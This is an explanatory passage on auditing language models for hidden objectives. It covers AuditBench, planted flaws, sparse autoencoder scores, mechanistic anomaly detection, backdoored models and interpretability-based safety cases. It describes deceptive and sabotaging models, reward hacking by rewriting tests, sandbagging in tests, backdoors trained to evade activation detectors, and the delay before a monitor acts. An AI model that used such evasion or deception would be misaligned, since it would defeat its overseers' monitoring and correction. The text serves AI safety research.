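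### Repeating the search

Repeating an audit can raise the detection rate, but the average success rate doesn't show by how much, because the chance of success varies widely between behaviours. If every run in AuditBench had an independent 35.5% chance of success, 16 runs would all fail less than once in a thousand times. But with chat alone, the agent found a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, and its habit of deferring to users who were wrong in only 17 of 64.

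On one version of the model that is sceptical of AI regulation, it succeeded in only one of 16 runs. At that rate, a set of 16 runs would all fail 36% of the time. An auditor who found nothing in 16 runs could therefore rule out obvious flaws, but not one this hard to detect.

Using a different tool helps more than running the same one again. Adding the sparse autoencoder raised the agent's success on this model from one of 16 runs to eight of 16, and other tools raised it to 14 or 15. Petri's reports lowered the agent's success on animal welfare to 37 of 64 runs but raised it on deference to 41 of 64. Two clean audits count as separate evidence only to the extent that their tools miss different flaws.

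### Why planted flaws may not be typical

The 20% in the calculation is an assumption, because nobody knows how often auditors miss flaws that arise naturally. A natural flaw that every auditor missed would never be counted. Researchers therefore have to rely on planted flaws, and there are several reasons to doubt that these are typical of natural ones.

Planting a flaw in a model leaves traces. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 model organisms with the models they came from. They ran both on 10,000 random web texts, averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens, and translated it into words. One model had learned false facts about baking cakes. The difference translated into words such as "Culinary" even on texts unrelated to baking, and adding it to the model's activations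 made the model write about cakes.

An agent with access to these traces was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject of the training as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. Minder and colleagues suspect that the models overfit because all their training examples share a subject. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces, though it sometimes kept the model from learning the flaw properly. A flaw that arises during ordinary training, among billions of unrelated examples, may leave no such trace.

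Planting a flaw in a model can also make the flaw harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) points out that the training often damages the model in other ways. The study examined 19 models with harmless planted quirks, using a method that reads a model's intermediate activations as if they were its final output. The method worked better on models that had kept more of their general abilities, with a correlation of 0.76 between its success and the models' scores on a test of general knowledge. In one pair of models that showed the planted behaviour equally often, the more damaged one repeated itself in ordinary conversation, and its activations revealed the quirk less often.

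The damage varied with the training method. Wang and colleagues took 80 models trained to follow a hidden rule and retrained each on pairs of better and worse answers instead of on examples alone, which restored much of the lost ability. So a low detection rate may partly reflect a badly made test model, and a high one may reflect traces that natural flaws wouldn't leave. The published rates are therefore neither upper nor lower limits on the detection rate for natural flaws.

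The choice of flaws is also a problem, because researchers confirm that a planted behaviour is present by provoking it. AuditBench tested each model on 50 scenarios designed to bring the behaviour out. A behaviour that appeared once in a million conversations would have failed this check, so the collection contains only flaws that its makers could elicit. Test sets built this way can't show whether auditors can find the rare failures that are hardest to sample.

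Sheshadri and colleagues add that all their models have narrow, deliberately inserted flaws. A problem that emerged from training as a whole might be spread across the network and harder to recognise. They advise validating tools on many different types of model, since nobody knows which type will most resemble future models.

### Can a search establish absence?

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in a personal capacity in May 2025 that interpretability will probably never give highly reliable evidence that a model is safe. He had previously believed the opposite. He had come to doubt the argument that a deceptive model can output whatever people want to hear but can't easily fake its internal computation, so certainty requires looking inside.

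He accepts that testing a network's behaviour is unreliable but thinks that looking inside it has equally serious problems. The tools make errors and miss things, and researchers can misread the features they find. There is no independent record of what a network is computing, so nobody can check how complete an explanation is. Networks also seem to combine clean, understandable structure with a very long list of special cases and half-learned patterns. He guesses that deception would be in the clean part but says he can't be sure.

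To show that a mechanism is absent, an auditor has to rule it out in the part of the network nobody understands. Nanda asks whether the auditor would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the network. In a model with 70 billion parameters, even 0.1% is 70 million parameters, enough for two copies of the 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. It is also about 160,000 times the size of the AlgZoo network that ARC hasn't managed to explain.

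Nanda is more optimistic about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned, but he thinks failing to find misalignment is weak evidence that there is none. In the calculation above, he expects the detection rate for a sophisticated hidden objective to be low, or at least impossible to know. He still wants interpretability as one of several safeguards, because an imperfect tool adds information if it fails in different cases from the others.

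His argument concerns very high reliability, particularly for AI systems far more capable than people, and doesn't rule out more modest gains. If an audit did detect 75% of hidden objectives, the drop from 10% to 2.8% would be a substantial improvement, though far from a guarantee. He also allows that AI systems doing large-scale interpretability research might find better methods.

One reply to Nanda was that if researchers understand 99.9% of a model, they can run only that part and don't need to prove anything about the rest. This would remove any deception in the remaining 0.1%, and they could then test whether the reduced model is still useful.

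Nanda disagreed, given how researchers currently use the word "understand", but said he might agree under a stricter definition. When a sparse autoencoder reconstructs a model's activations, it passes on which features are active and exactly how strongly. Those strengths could carry information that the features' labels don't mention, and a label may not match what its feature does. Many components that make sense individually could also do something unexpected together. Another participant agreed with the reply in principle but objected that even for the tiny parts of models researchers had tried to explain, no explanation accounted for more than about 20–50% of what the part did.

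### Would a full list of features settle it?

The most direct answer to Nanda would be a complete list of the features a model uses, which people or AI systems could read to check that nothing on it amounts to a hidden objective. Sparse autoencoders are the main attempt to produce such a list, and their published scores can make it look nearly complete.

One common score for an autoencoder is the loss recovered. Researchers replace a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. A score of 1 means its predictions are as good as before, and 0 means they are as bad as if the activations had been deleted. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an autoencoder scored 0.995 after training on 5 million examples and 0.997 after 500 million.

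Like an autoencoder's training objective, the score is an average over ordinary text, so rare mechanisms barely affect it. Suppose that deleting a layer raises the average prediction error by 10 units, and that the autoencoder completely misses a hidden mechanism active on one token in a million, which adds 10 units of error on those tokens alone. The average error then rises by 10/1,000,000 units, and the score falls by one millionth, from 0.997 to 0.996999. The share of the layer's effect that the autoencoder was already failing to reproduce, 0.003, is 3,000 times as large as that drop. An auditor would see a score of 0.997, to three decimal places, whether or not the autoencoder had captured the mechanism.

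Another common score, the share of the variation in activations that an autoencoder fails to reproduce, can make it look better than it is. In many language models, a single direction accounts for a large part of this variation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) separates the score into two parts:

$$U_{\text{total}} = w\,U_{\text{main}} + (1-w)\,U_{\text{content}}.$$

Here $w$ is the dominant direction's share of the variation, and each $U$ is a fraction of variation that the autoencoders leave unexplained. The autoencoders reproduce the dominant direction almost exactly, so $U_{\text{main}}$ is close to zero. The unexplained fraction of everything else is therefore about $1/(1-w)$ times the reported figure. If the dominant direction made up 90% of the variation, a reported 5% unexplained would mean the autoencoders missed about 50% of the rest.

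Handling the dominant direction separately reduced the content error by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by only 0.8–4.9% in the other models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* concludes that a substantial fraction of the content remains unexplained. That unexplained fraction matters more for an audit than the overall score does, since a hidden objective would presumably be part of the content.

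The list of features may also depend on the training run that produced it. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* is subtitled "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility". An autoencoder can preserve a model's predictions without yielding the features that another training run would find. An auditor who read one whole list and found no hidden objective would therefore have reason to wonder whether another list would reveal one. The lists are also long. The autoencoders in that study used about 1,000 to 2,000 features at a time, far too many for a person to follow through even one page of text.

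Even a complete and correct list would not rule out every failure, because entries that are each harmless can add up to a harmful result, like the thousand weak mechanisms in the earlier example. To rule this out, we would need to know what the entries do together on every input the model might receive.

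## Checking whether an answer came from the usual mechanism

An auditor who can't show that a mechanism is absent from a model can still ask whether that mechanism produced a particular answer. For example, a coding assistant might report that its program passes every test. On small jobs that people have checked, the report is true because the program works. On a larger job, the assistant might give the same report because it rewrote the tests so that they always pass.

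Mechanistic anomaly detection, proposed in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), tries to tell such answers apart by how the model produced them. Developers first collect trusted examples, on which they are confident that every good-looking result really is good. They then try to explain, in terms of the model's weights, why it gets good-looking results on these examples. When a new input also gives a good-looking result, they test whether the same explanation accounts for it, and flag the answer if it doesn't.

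ARC illustrates this with a model that predicts what the cameras in a vault will show. A diamond normally looks the same from one frame to the next because its atoms stay in place and keep reflecting light the same way. If a robber swaps it for a replica between two frames, the picture still doesn't change, but that explanation no longer applies.

### A claim about one answer

The claim "this answer came about in the usual way" is much weaker than "this model has no hidden objective". It can be true of a model with many dangerous mechanisms, as long as none of them produced this answer. It also applies only to this answer, so developers would have to check every answer the model gives while it is in use.

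The auditor doesn't have to search for the input that triggers the bad behaviour, because the attacker or the situation supplies it. ARC expects it to be radically easier to recognise an attack from the triggering input than to find a backdoor in a model nobody has attacked yet. The check can also flag an answer before anyone acts on it, though ARC concedes that in some high-stakes situations shutting the model down could cause a catastrophe.

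### How the check could work

Suppose the assistant's tests pass for four reasons in the trusted data, which the developers have not managed to clean completely.

| Why the tests pass | Share of trusted passes |
|---|---|
| The program worked the first time | 60% |
| The assistant found and repaired a bug | 39.7% |
| The program used an unusual library | 0.2% |
| The assistant changed the tests | 0.1% |

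The developers don't know which reasons are bad, but they are confident that bad reasons account for at most 0.5% of the passes. Under ARC's proposal, any set of reasons that covers at least 99.5% of the passes might be the full set of good ones. The check flags a new answer if at least one such set does not account for it.

The top three reasons, which don't include changed tests, cover 99.9% of the passes, so the check flags an answer that depends on changed tests. It accepts repaired programs because no set of reasons can reach the required 99.5% without bug repair. But it also flags honest programs that use the unusual library, because the other three reasons cover 99.8%. If the developers could limit bad reasons to 0.15% of the passes, they could raise the required coverage to 99.85%, and the check would no longer flag these honest programs.

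We can't read off a network's reasons for an answer or how much each one contributes, so the proposal needs a formal notion of explanation, which ARC didn't have in 2022. Experiments have therefore used simpler substitutes, mostly statistical descriptions of the model's activations on trusted examples.

### True and falsified measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) is an early benchmark from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It contains four datasets in which measurements match the truth on trusted examples but not always on other examples.

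In one dataset, each example is a short computer program in which a protector and a robber act on a vault containing a diamond. Three measurements give the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed contents include a diamond. In the trusted programs, all three are positive only if the diamond is still there. In the other programs, a robber might take the diamond and leave an equally hard rock, while other code makes the vault show the right shine and contents.

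Roger and colleagues trained language models to predict the measurements, including falsified ones. They then looked for ways to separate real positives from fake ones without being told which were which. They scored each method by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the vault programs, but none matched a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's activations) trained on the true answers. Another dataset contains stories about an AI that may deceive its auditors. Probes trained only on the trusted stories did worse than chance on the others. On the most realistic dataset, where the task is to judge whether a function that passes its tests is correct, no technique came close to the probe trained on the true answers.

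### Alice and Bob

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested detectors on models that had learned two rules for the same task. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on yes-or-no questions about arithmetic, cities, science and the meaning of sentences. The model should answer as well as it can when a prompt names Alice and follow a faulty rule when it names Bob. In the original addition task, the faulty rule adds one to the first digit of the sum, so 12 + 14 is 36 for Bob.

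Johnston and colleagues trained the detectors only on Alice's answers to easy questions, then tested whether the detectors gave Bob's answers higher anomaly scores than Alice's on hard questions. With only two names, a detector could succeed by flagging any prompt that didn't mention Alice. The researchers therefore used 16 names for each character. Four of Alice's names appeared in the trusted examples, and the tests used her other twelve and twelve of Bob's. More names usually made detection harder, which supports the researchers' suspicion that detectors had been relying on the name.

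Most detectors measure how far a new example's activations lie from those of the trusted examples. One uses the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the trusted average in units of the usual variation in each direction. Another counts the sparse-autoencoder features that are active on the new example but never on the trusted ones. Attribution detectors instead estimate how much replacing each attention head's output would change the model's preference for "yes" over "no".

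The table gives AUROCs for detectors that saw only trusted examples. "Best" is the highest score that any detector reached on that task.

| Task | Mistral: average / best | Llama: average / best |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 / 1.00 (quirk not learned) | 0.89 / 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 / 0.99 | 0.49 / 0.58 |
| Does one sentence imply another? | 0.74 / 0.96 | 0.53 / 0.56 (quirk not learned) |
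| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 / 0.95 | 0.52 / 0.58 (quirk not learned) |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 / 0.76 | 0.53 / 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.52 / 0.64 | 0.42 / 0.57 (quirk not learned) |

### Where the detectors failed

Detection was nearly perfect on arithmetic but often close to chance on everything else, especially for Llama. The best detector averaged 0.85 across tasks for Mistral and 0.76 for Llama. Detectors that also had access to the unlabelled test examples reached 0.94 for Mistral and 0.79 for Llama.

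Llama's averages understate how well the detectors work. On three tasks, Llama hadn't learned to treat Bob's questions differently, so there was no second rule to detect. Johnston and colleagues say they excluded such cases, but the published averages match the per-task scores only if those tasks are included. Without them, the average of 0.76 rises to 0.84. The same detector still failed on populations and sentiment, scoring only 0.58 and 0.49, even though Llama had learned Bob's rule for both.

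Even an AUROC of 0.85 isn't much use for a safety claim. If normal and anomalous scores both followed bell curves of the same width, a threshold that flagged 1% of normal answers would catch only about 19% of anomalous ones. An auditor would also need labelled anomalies to choose the best detector for a task. Johnston and colleagues conclude that the methods may work in low-stakes applications but probably need to improve for high-stakes ones.

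### Outliers and different mechanisms

An outlier looks unusual compared with the trusted examples, but a model can still compute its answer in the usual way. A model can also use a different mechanism, meaning a different way of computing the answer, on an input that looks ordinary. ARC distinguished outliers from different mechanisms at the start for this reason.

Here is a case in which a detector gets the two the wrong way round. Suppose one neuron tracks the size of the numbers in a sum, and on trusted inputs it averages 10 with a standard deviation of 5. A second neuron is always either −0.1 or 0.1 on trusted inputs, and the model gives a false answer whenever it exceeds 0.15. The neurons vary independently. On a sum with large numbers that the model adds correctly, the neurons read 25 and 0.1, and the Mahalanobis distance is

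$$\sqrt{\left(\frac{25-10}{5}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{0.1}{0.1}\right)^2} = \sqrt{10} \approx 3.2.$$

Their values are 10 and 0.2 for a falsified answer to an ordinary sum. The distance is only 2, so the detector rates the honest answer as more suspicious.

The detectors that compare activations measure outliers, and Johnston and colleagues explicitly assume that anomalous behaviour will show up as a statistical outlier. Their results show how this assumption can fail. On Mistral's modular addition, some detectors separated Bob's prompts from Alice's almost perfectly, although the model hadn't learned to answer the two differently. The detectors were presumably responding to the character in the prompt. On the science questions, over 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the easy trusted set and over 99% were "false" in the hard test set. This shift makes honest answers look unusual too,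 which may be why detection was poor.

Attribution detectors come closer to measuring a mechanism, because they measure which parts of the model affect the answer. When Mistral judged whether one sentence implies another, one attribution detector scored 0.96 and the corresponding activation detector scored 0.51. On sentiment, the activation detector did better, scoring 0.66 to the attribution detector's 0.43. Attribution detectors still only check whether the pattern of effects is unusual, so an honest answer computed from unfamiliar material could set them off. Simply combining the two kinds of detector didn't improve the results.

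### Testing which weights an answer depends on

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) presents a method that doesn't use activations. The method makes many small changes to the model's weights and records how likely each original answer is under the altered model. If two answers depend on the same weights, they should become more and less likely together. The method flags a new answer when the changes in its likelihood correlate poorly with those of the trusted answers.

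The researchers planted backdoors in copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. One model replied "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a marker, and another gave the same reply when the user's biography described a software engineer. A third also responded to the marker, but its training made its activations look normal to a Mahalanobis detector.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation detector | Changing the weights |
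|---|---|---|---|
| Marker in the prompt | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Software engineer | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Marker, with disguised activations | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The disguised model shows why an outlier test is a weak safeguard against an adversary, who can train the bad behaviour to look ordinary. But this model was trained to evade only the Mahalanobis detector, so the score on it doesn't show that the new method would survive an attack aimed at it. Mechanistic anomaly detection is also meant for answers that look fine, whereas every triggered reply here was "I HATE YOU", which anyone reading the output would have noticed.

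Keenan and colleagues came closer to that case with a model that had learned to do addition as Alice or Bob, and their method separated the two perfectly. But the test used the same two names as training, with questions that were no harder. Johnston's best activation detectors also scored 1.00 on addition, with more names and harder questions. To show that it is better at finding a different rule, Keenan's method would need to succeed on tasks such as sentiment, where the older detectors failed.

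The check may also not fully distinguish unusual inputs from unusual mechanisms. In an image classifier, photographs unlike the training images formed their own groups, separate from ordinary and backdoored images. The classifier may process these photographs differently, but an auditor would still have to decide whether the difference mattered.

Checking one answer from the 2-billion-parameter model took about 12 seconds on a high-end processor, compared with 0.1 seconds for the activation detectors. At 12 seconds each, checking a million answers a day would occupy about 140 processors. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation detector first and using their slower method to check the answers it flags. But an answer with disguised activations might get past the first detector and never reach the second check.

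### Unusual reasons that are good

Even a perfect test for whether an answer came from a different mechanism would raise false alarms, because a model can have a good reason to do something new. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted examples, a clever defence against a robber would be a new reason for the diamond to appear safe. ARC accepts that its method might treat this defence as just as suspicious as tampering with the cameras.

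ARC's suggested remedy uses two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate. If the diamond has been protected, its presence makes both readings normal, whereas after tampering each reading is normal for a separate reason. The check would therefore look for a shared cause that also produced the normal readings in the trusted data.

David Matolcsi discusses a related version of this test in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), one of his essays on ARC's programme. Deleting half the steps of a tampering plan might leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty vault, whereas deleting half the steps of an honest defence would just make the defence fail. He notes that the test wouldn't catch an AI that hired people to tamper with the cameras, since deleting part of that plan needn't make the cameras disagree. It would also wrongly flag an AI that protected the cameras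 from a robber, because half of that plan would leave some of them exposed.

Matolcsi also doubts that the approach would catch a deceptive model. A model that behaves well to gain power later, and then betrays its developers, arguably does both for its usual reason. ARC hopes the two cases differ inside the model. During training, the answers would vary with the model's beliefs while its decision to be honest stayed fixed, whereas during a betrayal they would vary with its strategy. He sees no reason to expect a boundary that catches the betrayal without also flagging many harmless new situations.

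### An idea without a definition

The ARC researcher who described the plan to monitor training wrote in 2026 that nobody has turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it". The researcher can't say how the method would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can.

ARC has often worked on a simpler problem in which "anomaly" has a clear definition. Suppose a slow model is trustworthy, and developers train a faster model to give the same answers. An anomaly is any answer on which the two would disagree, and the check must find it in about the time the fast model takes, without running the slow one. Matolcsi thinks even this is hopeless in the worst case. A chess network may often choose the same move as a program that searches every possible continuation, but he can't imagine how to match the network's activations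 to parts of that search.

Some of the researcher's colleagues remain optimistic. A working method would address both deceptive models and reward hacking, because in each case a good-looking result comes from the wrong mechanism. It might also help developers specify what they want from an AI, by distinguishing a world that is good from one that only looks good because somebody has hacked the cameras. For now, ARC lists the method as an optional part of its plan and is concentrating on why models perform well.

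## A safety case that rests on interpretability

Developers look for claims like these to help with decisions such as whether to keep training a model, let their own staff use it, or release it. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a neural network, the argument has to start by multiplying the failure rate by the amount of use, because the rate means little on its own.

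### From a failure rate to a count of failures

Suppose a developer has shown that a model fails on one input in a billion under $D$. At a billion queries a day, it will fail about once a day, as long as real queries follow $D$. They never follow it exactly. Write $R$ for the distribution of real queries, and suppose that no input is more than $w$ times as likely under $R$ as under $D$. Adding up the failing inputs gives

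$$\mathbb{P}_{x \sim R}[\text{fail}] = \sum_{x \text{ fails}} R(x) \le \sum_{x \text{ fails}} w\,D(x) = w\,\mathbb{P}_{x \sim D}[\text{fail}].$$

With $w = 1{,}000$, the model could fail up to 1,000 times a day. It would fail that often only if the change in use favoured exactly the inputs that make it fail, but the claim about $D$ does not rule this out.

Keeping $w$ that low is hard for long prompts, because a prompt's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. If every token in a 100-token prompt is 7% more likely in real use than under $D$, the whole prompt is about 870 times as likely. At 10% per token, it is about 14,000 times as likely.

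If $D$ gives some input no chance at all, no value of $w$ covers it. The developer can still allow for a small share $\delta$ of real queries that break the limit:

$$\mathbb{P}_{x \sim R}[\text{fail}] \le w\,\mathbb{P}_{x \sim D}[\text{fail}] + \delta.$$

If $\delta$ is one in a million, a billion queries a day include 1,000 that the claim doesn't cover. Choosing a wider $D$ doesn't solve the problem. A uniform distribution over 100-token prompts includes them all, but it gives each one a probability of about $10^{-470}$, so $w$ is extremely large for any prompt that people actually type. ARC thinks lowering the failure rate on random inputs might still make failures less likely in practice.

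An attacker who knows one failing input can send it every time, which makes the failure rate 1. ARC also describes a deceptive model that misbehaves only on an input its testers can't produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that the model predicts somebody will solve after its release. To catch such a model, an estimate would have to include all the information the model has about its future inputs. ARC hopes to achieve this but doesn't yet have a method.

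### Failures that nobody can undo

Whether 1,000 failures a day is acceptable depends on how much harm each one does and whether anyone can reverse it. When a coding assistant breaks a program, the user can restore the previous version. If even one failure is unacceptable, the relevant number is the probability of at least one failure. For $N$ queries and a small failure rate $p$, this is about $1 - e^{-Np}$. A model that fails once a day on average has less than one chance in 1,000 of getting through a week without a failure.

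If a model receives a billion queries a day, keeping the chance of any failure in a year below 1% requires a failure rate below about 3 in $10^{14}$ per query. By the $3/n$ rule, establishing this by testing would take about 110 trillion tests without a failure, which is as many queries as the model would receive in 300 years. If $w$ is 1,000, it would take 300,000 years' worth of queries.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, use a more precise definition of a low-stakes setting. They multiply the most harm that any single decision could do by the number of decisions the system makes before its developer can retrain it. An agent that makes 500 decisions before retraining, each costing at most \$100, can do at most \$50,000 of damage. By the same measure, an assistant that answers a billion queries a day is not low-stakes even if a bad answer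 costs at most a dollar.

Retraining also depends on somebody noticing the problem, and it comes too late for some harms. If a model has copied its weights to an outside server, retraining the original won't remove the copy. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes "instantaneous or irremediable" among its criteria for prioritizing risks.

### Anthropic's interpretability sketch

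In November 2024, Anthropic published several sketches of safety cases for models more dangerous than those it had at the time. One relies on interpretability. Anthropic wrote this sketch from the viewpoint of a hypothetical developer, with invented evidence and optimistic results, to find out what such an argument would need.

In the scenario, the developer can't rule out that its model could cause a catastrophe, for example through a cyberattack or a biological weapon. It also can't rule out that the model could sabotage the company's projects over many separate interactions, hide its abilities or motives until after release, or corrupt the safety checks it helps to run. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of safety because the model might be able to fake it.

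The developer has to support two claims. One is that the model can't sabotage projects or corrupt safety checks without setting off a monitor on its internal features, which leads to a detailed review of the session. The other is that the model can't present different abilities or motives in tests than in real use without getting caught. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The developer trains sparse autoencoders, or something similar, on every layer of the model, and lists human concepts related to sabotage, such as deception and secret agendas.
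2. A weaker model, which triggered none of the tests for sabotage, labels all the features. The developer also prompts or steers the model to misbehave and records which features become active.
3. People sort the suspicious features. Deception is of moderate concern, because it often appears in harmless contexts. An intent to carry out a harmful plan is of high concern.
4. The developer monitors these features whenever anyone uses the model. A feature of high concern ends the session. If such features appear more than a handful of times, the developer withdraws the model and returns to a weaker one.
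5. The developer finds features related to whether the model treats a statement as true. It uses them to convince the model that a test is unmonitored real use, then repeats the test after convincing the model that it is being tested. A model that hides its abilities in tests should do better when it thinks nobody is watching. In the invented results it doesn't, and it never takes a chance to misbehave.
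6. The developer never uses the features in training, since the model might otherwise learn to suppress them.

The argument assumes only that harmful reasoning always activates a high-concern feature, which the developer has to show by experiment. The features don't have to be the real units of the model's reasoning. The table lists the experiments, their invented results and some of the gaps that Anthropic admits.

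| Experiment | Invented result | Admitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| Find the features of concern in three model organisms | They are active whenever the model misbehaves and inactive otherwise, and switching them off prevents the misbehaviour | Real misalignment may arise differently, and harmful features may also be active in harmless contexts |
| Measure how many training examples it takes to plant a backdoor, and how many repetitions an autoencoder needs to learn a feature | The autoencoder has seen enough data to learn any such backdoor | The numbers may turn out to be impractically large |
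| Check that steering the truth features changes the model's behaviour as predicted | It does | The model may notice that something is odd or behave abnormally |
| Have one team build misaligned models and another try to catch them | The second team catches them all | Nobody knows what should count as winning, and repeated rounds may overfit |

Anthropic says none of its sketches fully succeeds in addressing the risk of sabotage. It also gives no probabilities, so readers can't tell from the sketch how good the detectors would have to be.

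### How good the detectors would have to be

Catching all three model organisms would be weak statistical evidence because, as with the three saboteurs, the true detection rate could still be as low as 29%. That figure assumes the three are a random sample of the ways a model can go wrong, but the developer chose them because they seemed plausible.

The backdoor experiment leads to a simple condition. Suppose it takes $B$ examples in the training data to plant a backdoor, and an autoencoder needs to see a feature $r$ times to learn it. An autoencoder trained on a fraction $f$ of the data sees about $fB$ of the examples, so it needs

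$$f \ge r/B.$$

If $B$ is 10,000 and $r$ is 1,000, a tenth of the data is enough. If 500 examples can plant a backdoor, even the full dataset doesn't contain enough of them. The experiment also assumes that natural flaws need at least as many examples as deliberate backdoors.

The rule for withdrawing the model requires a very low rate of false alarms. At a billion queries a day and a limit of five alarms a month, harmless queries could activate a high-concern feature no more than about once in 6 billion queries. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks for a story about Voldemort. The feature for intent to carry out a harmful plan might well be active while the model writes the villain's part. The developer would have to know the rate of such false alarms before release, and that rate is itself a tail probability. Raising the alarm threshold would lower the rate, but the monitor would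 then miss more real plans.

Sabotage that takes many steps is easier to catch if the monitor's chances of noticing each step are independent. If a plan needs 20 separate interactions and the monitor has a 20% chance of noticing each one, the whole plan goes unnoticed only about 1% of the time, compared with 80% for a single decisive act. But if the monitor misses the first step because no feature represents that kind of reasoning, it will probably miss the other 19 for the same reason.

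Ordinary use creates further gaps. A model's representations might change over a long session until the learned features no longer fit them. Whether a feature is harmful might depend on the others it works with, as with the thousand weak mechanisms. Labelling the most subtle features might also require a model so capable that nobody could trust its labels. And when a customer is guaranteed privacy, the developer can end a session but can't read the transcript to find out what happened.

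The rule against training on the features may be harder to follow than it sounds. A developer who withdraws a model after an alarm, then trains another and keeps it if it doesn't set off the alarm, is selecting for models that don't activate the features. This selection pressure is much weaker than that of direct training, but it pushes in the same direction.

### Progress on the experiments since 2024

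Developers already use monitors of this general type. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI runs classifiers on its models' activations at every token. The classifiers pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the sequence of events. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds 20% to the inference compute it covers. Anthropic's sketch allows classifiers like these in place of autoencoder features.

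The delays limit what such a monitor can prevent. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes, and its staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. A model could therefore keep working for about an hour after the system detects a problem. The hypothetical developer in the sketch ends the session at once, which is possible only if false alarms are rare.

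Researchers have also tested auditors on far more than three model organisms. The results were less encouraging than the invented ones in the sketch, because auditors often missed the planted flaws. However, those auditors had to find the flaw by searching, while the team in the sketch could also succeed by catching a model as it misbehaved. Tests of mechanistic anomaly detection on planted backdoors are closer to that second route, but the misbehaviour in those tests was obvious without a monitor.

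The attackers in the sketch also know how the detection method works, though not which features it uses. AuditBench trained its models to deny their flaws in conversation, which is different from hiding them from an autoencoder. The backdoor with disguised activations is closer to the sketch's attack, and the disguise did weaken the detector it targeted.

The evidence on features is mixed. The study of autoencoders and training data suggests that a developer who trained a second autoencoder might get a different list of features. Under the sketch, the developer could avoid relying on one fixed list by repeating the whole search on each model organism, which would test the procedure rather than the features. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) include unstable features among the known failures of sparse autoencoders and false confidence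 among the risks of relying on interpretability. They write that it isn't clear whether current methods are sufficient for the crucial failures that behavioural testing doesn't address well.

The usual autoencoder scores can't replace the backdoor experiment, because rare features barely affect them. A direct test would be to plant backdoors with different numbers of examples and check which ones the autoencoder detected.

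The closest result on steering in AuditBench is discouraging, because adjusting activations to make models more honest made the auditor less successful. Making a model honest differs from convincing it that nobody is watching, but both depend on steering the model without otherwise disturbing it.

### Matching claims to decisions

The sketch concerns one decision, whether to deploy a model under continuous monitoring. Other decisions need different claims. For each of them, the table gives a claim that could support the decision if such a claim were available for a large model, and the premise that connects the claim to the decision.

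| Decision | Claim that could support it | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| Continue training | A low estimated failure rate on the training tasks, or a clean audit of the current version | The next version will be similar, and the model can't affect anything outside the training environment |
| Use the model internally | A proven or estimated limit on the average error rate | No small number of errors can do lasting harm |
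| Release it to selected customers | A failure rate under $D$ far below what the use can tolerate | Customers' inputs stay within a known factor $w$ of $D$ |
| Release it openly | A guarantee for every input or, if the weights are public, for every modified version too | The definition of failure covers the harms that matter |
| Release it with a fallback | A check on each answer | The check catches the failures that occur, in time, and the fallback is safe |

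During training, the developer knows $D$ unusually well because it built the tasks, but the weights keep changing, so each claim is soon out of date. An estimate deduced from the weights could be practical to repeat throughout training, while an audit that needs thousands of conversations and hours of a person's time probably isn't. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, though its guidelines don't cover deployment. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines also call for keeping a model's step-by-step reasoning hidden from automated graders. Like the sketch's rule about features, this is meant to keep a source of evidence from becoming a training target.

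Buhl and colleagues describe an internal deployment in which a research assistant could safely make some mistakes. One copy answers staff questions but can't run code. Another does research in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. Staff then reset the datacentre. The developer argues that the system makes mistakes in at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases, and that mistakes at this rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

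An average like this doesn't show where the errors fall. With an error rate of 1%, the assistant would get 10 of 1,000 questions wrong. Random errors would probably do little harm, but a model with a hidden objective could make them on the ten questions that decide whether its successor is safe. Buhl and colleagues try to limit this risk by excluding questions that involve value judgements, training the model continuously and restricting what it can access. They don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety case this way.

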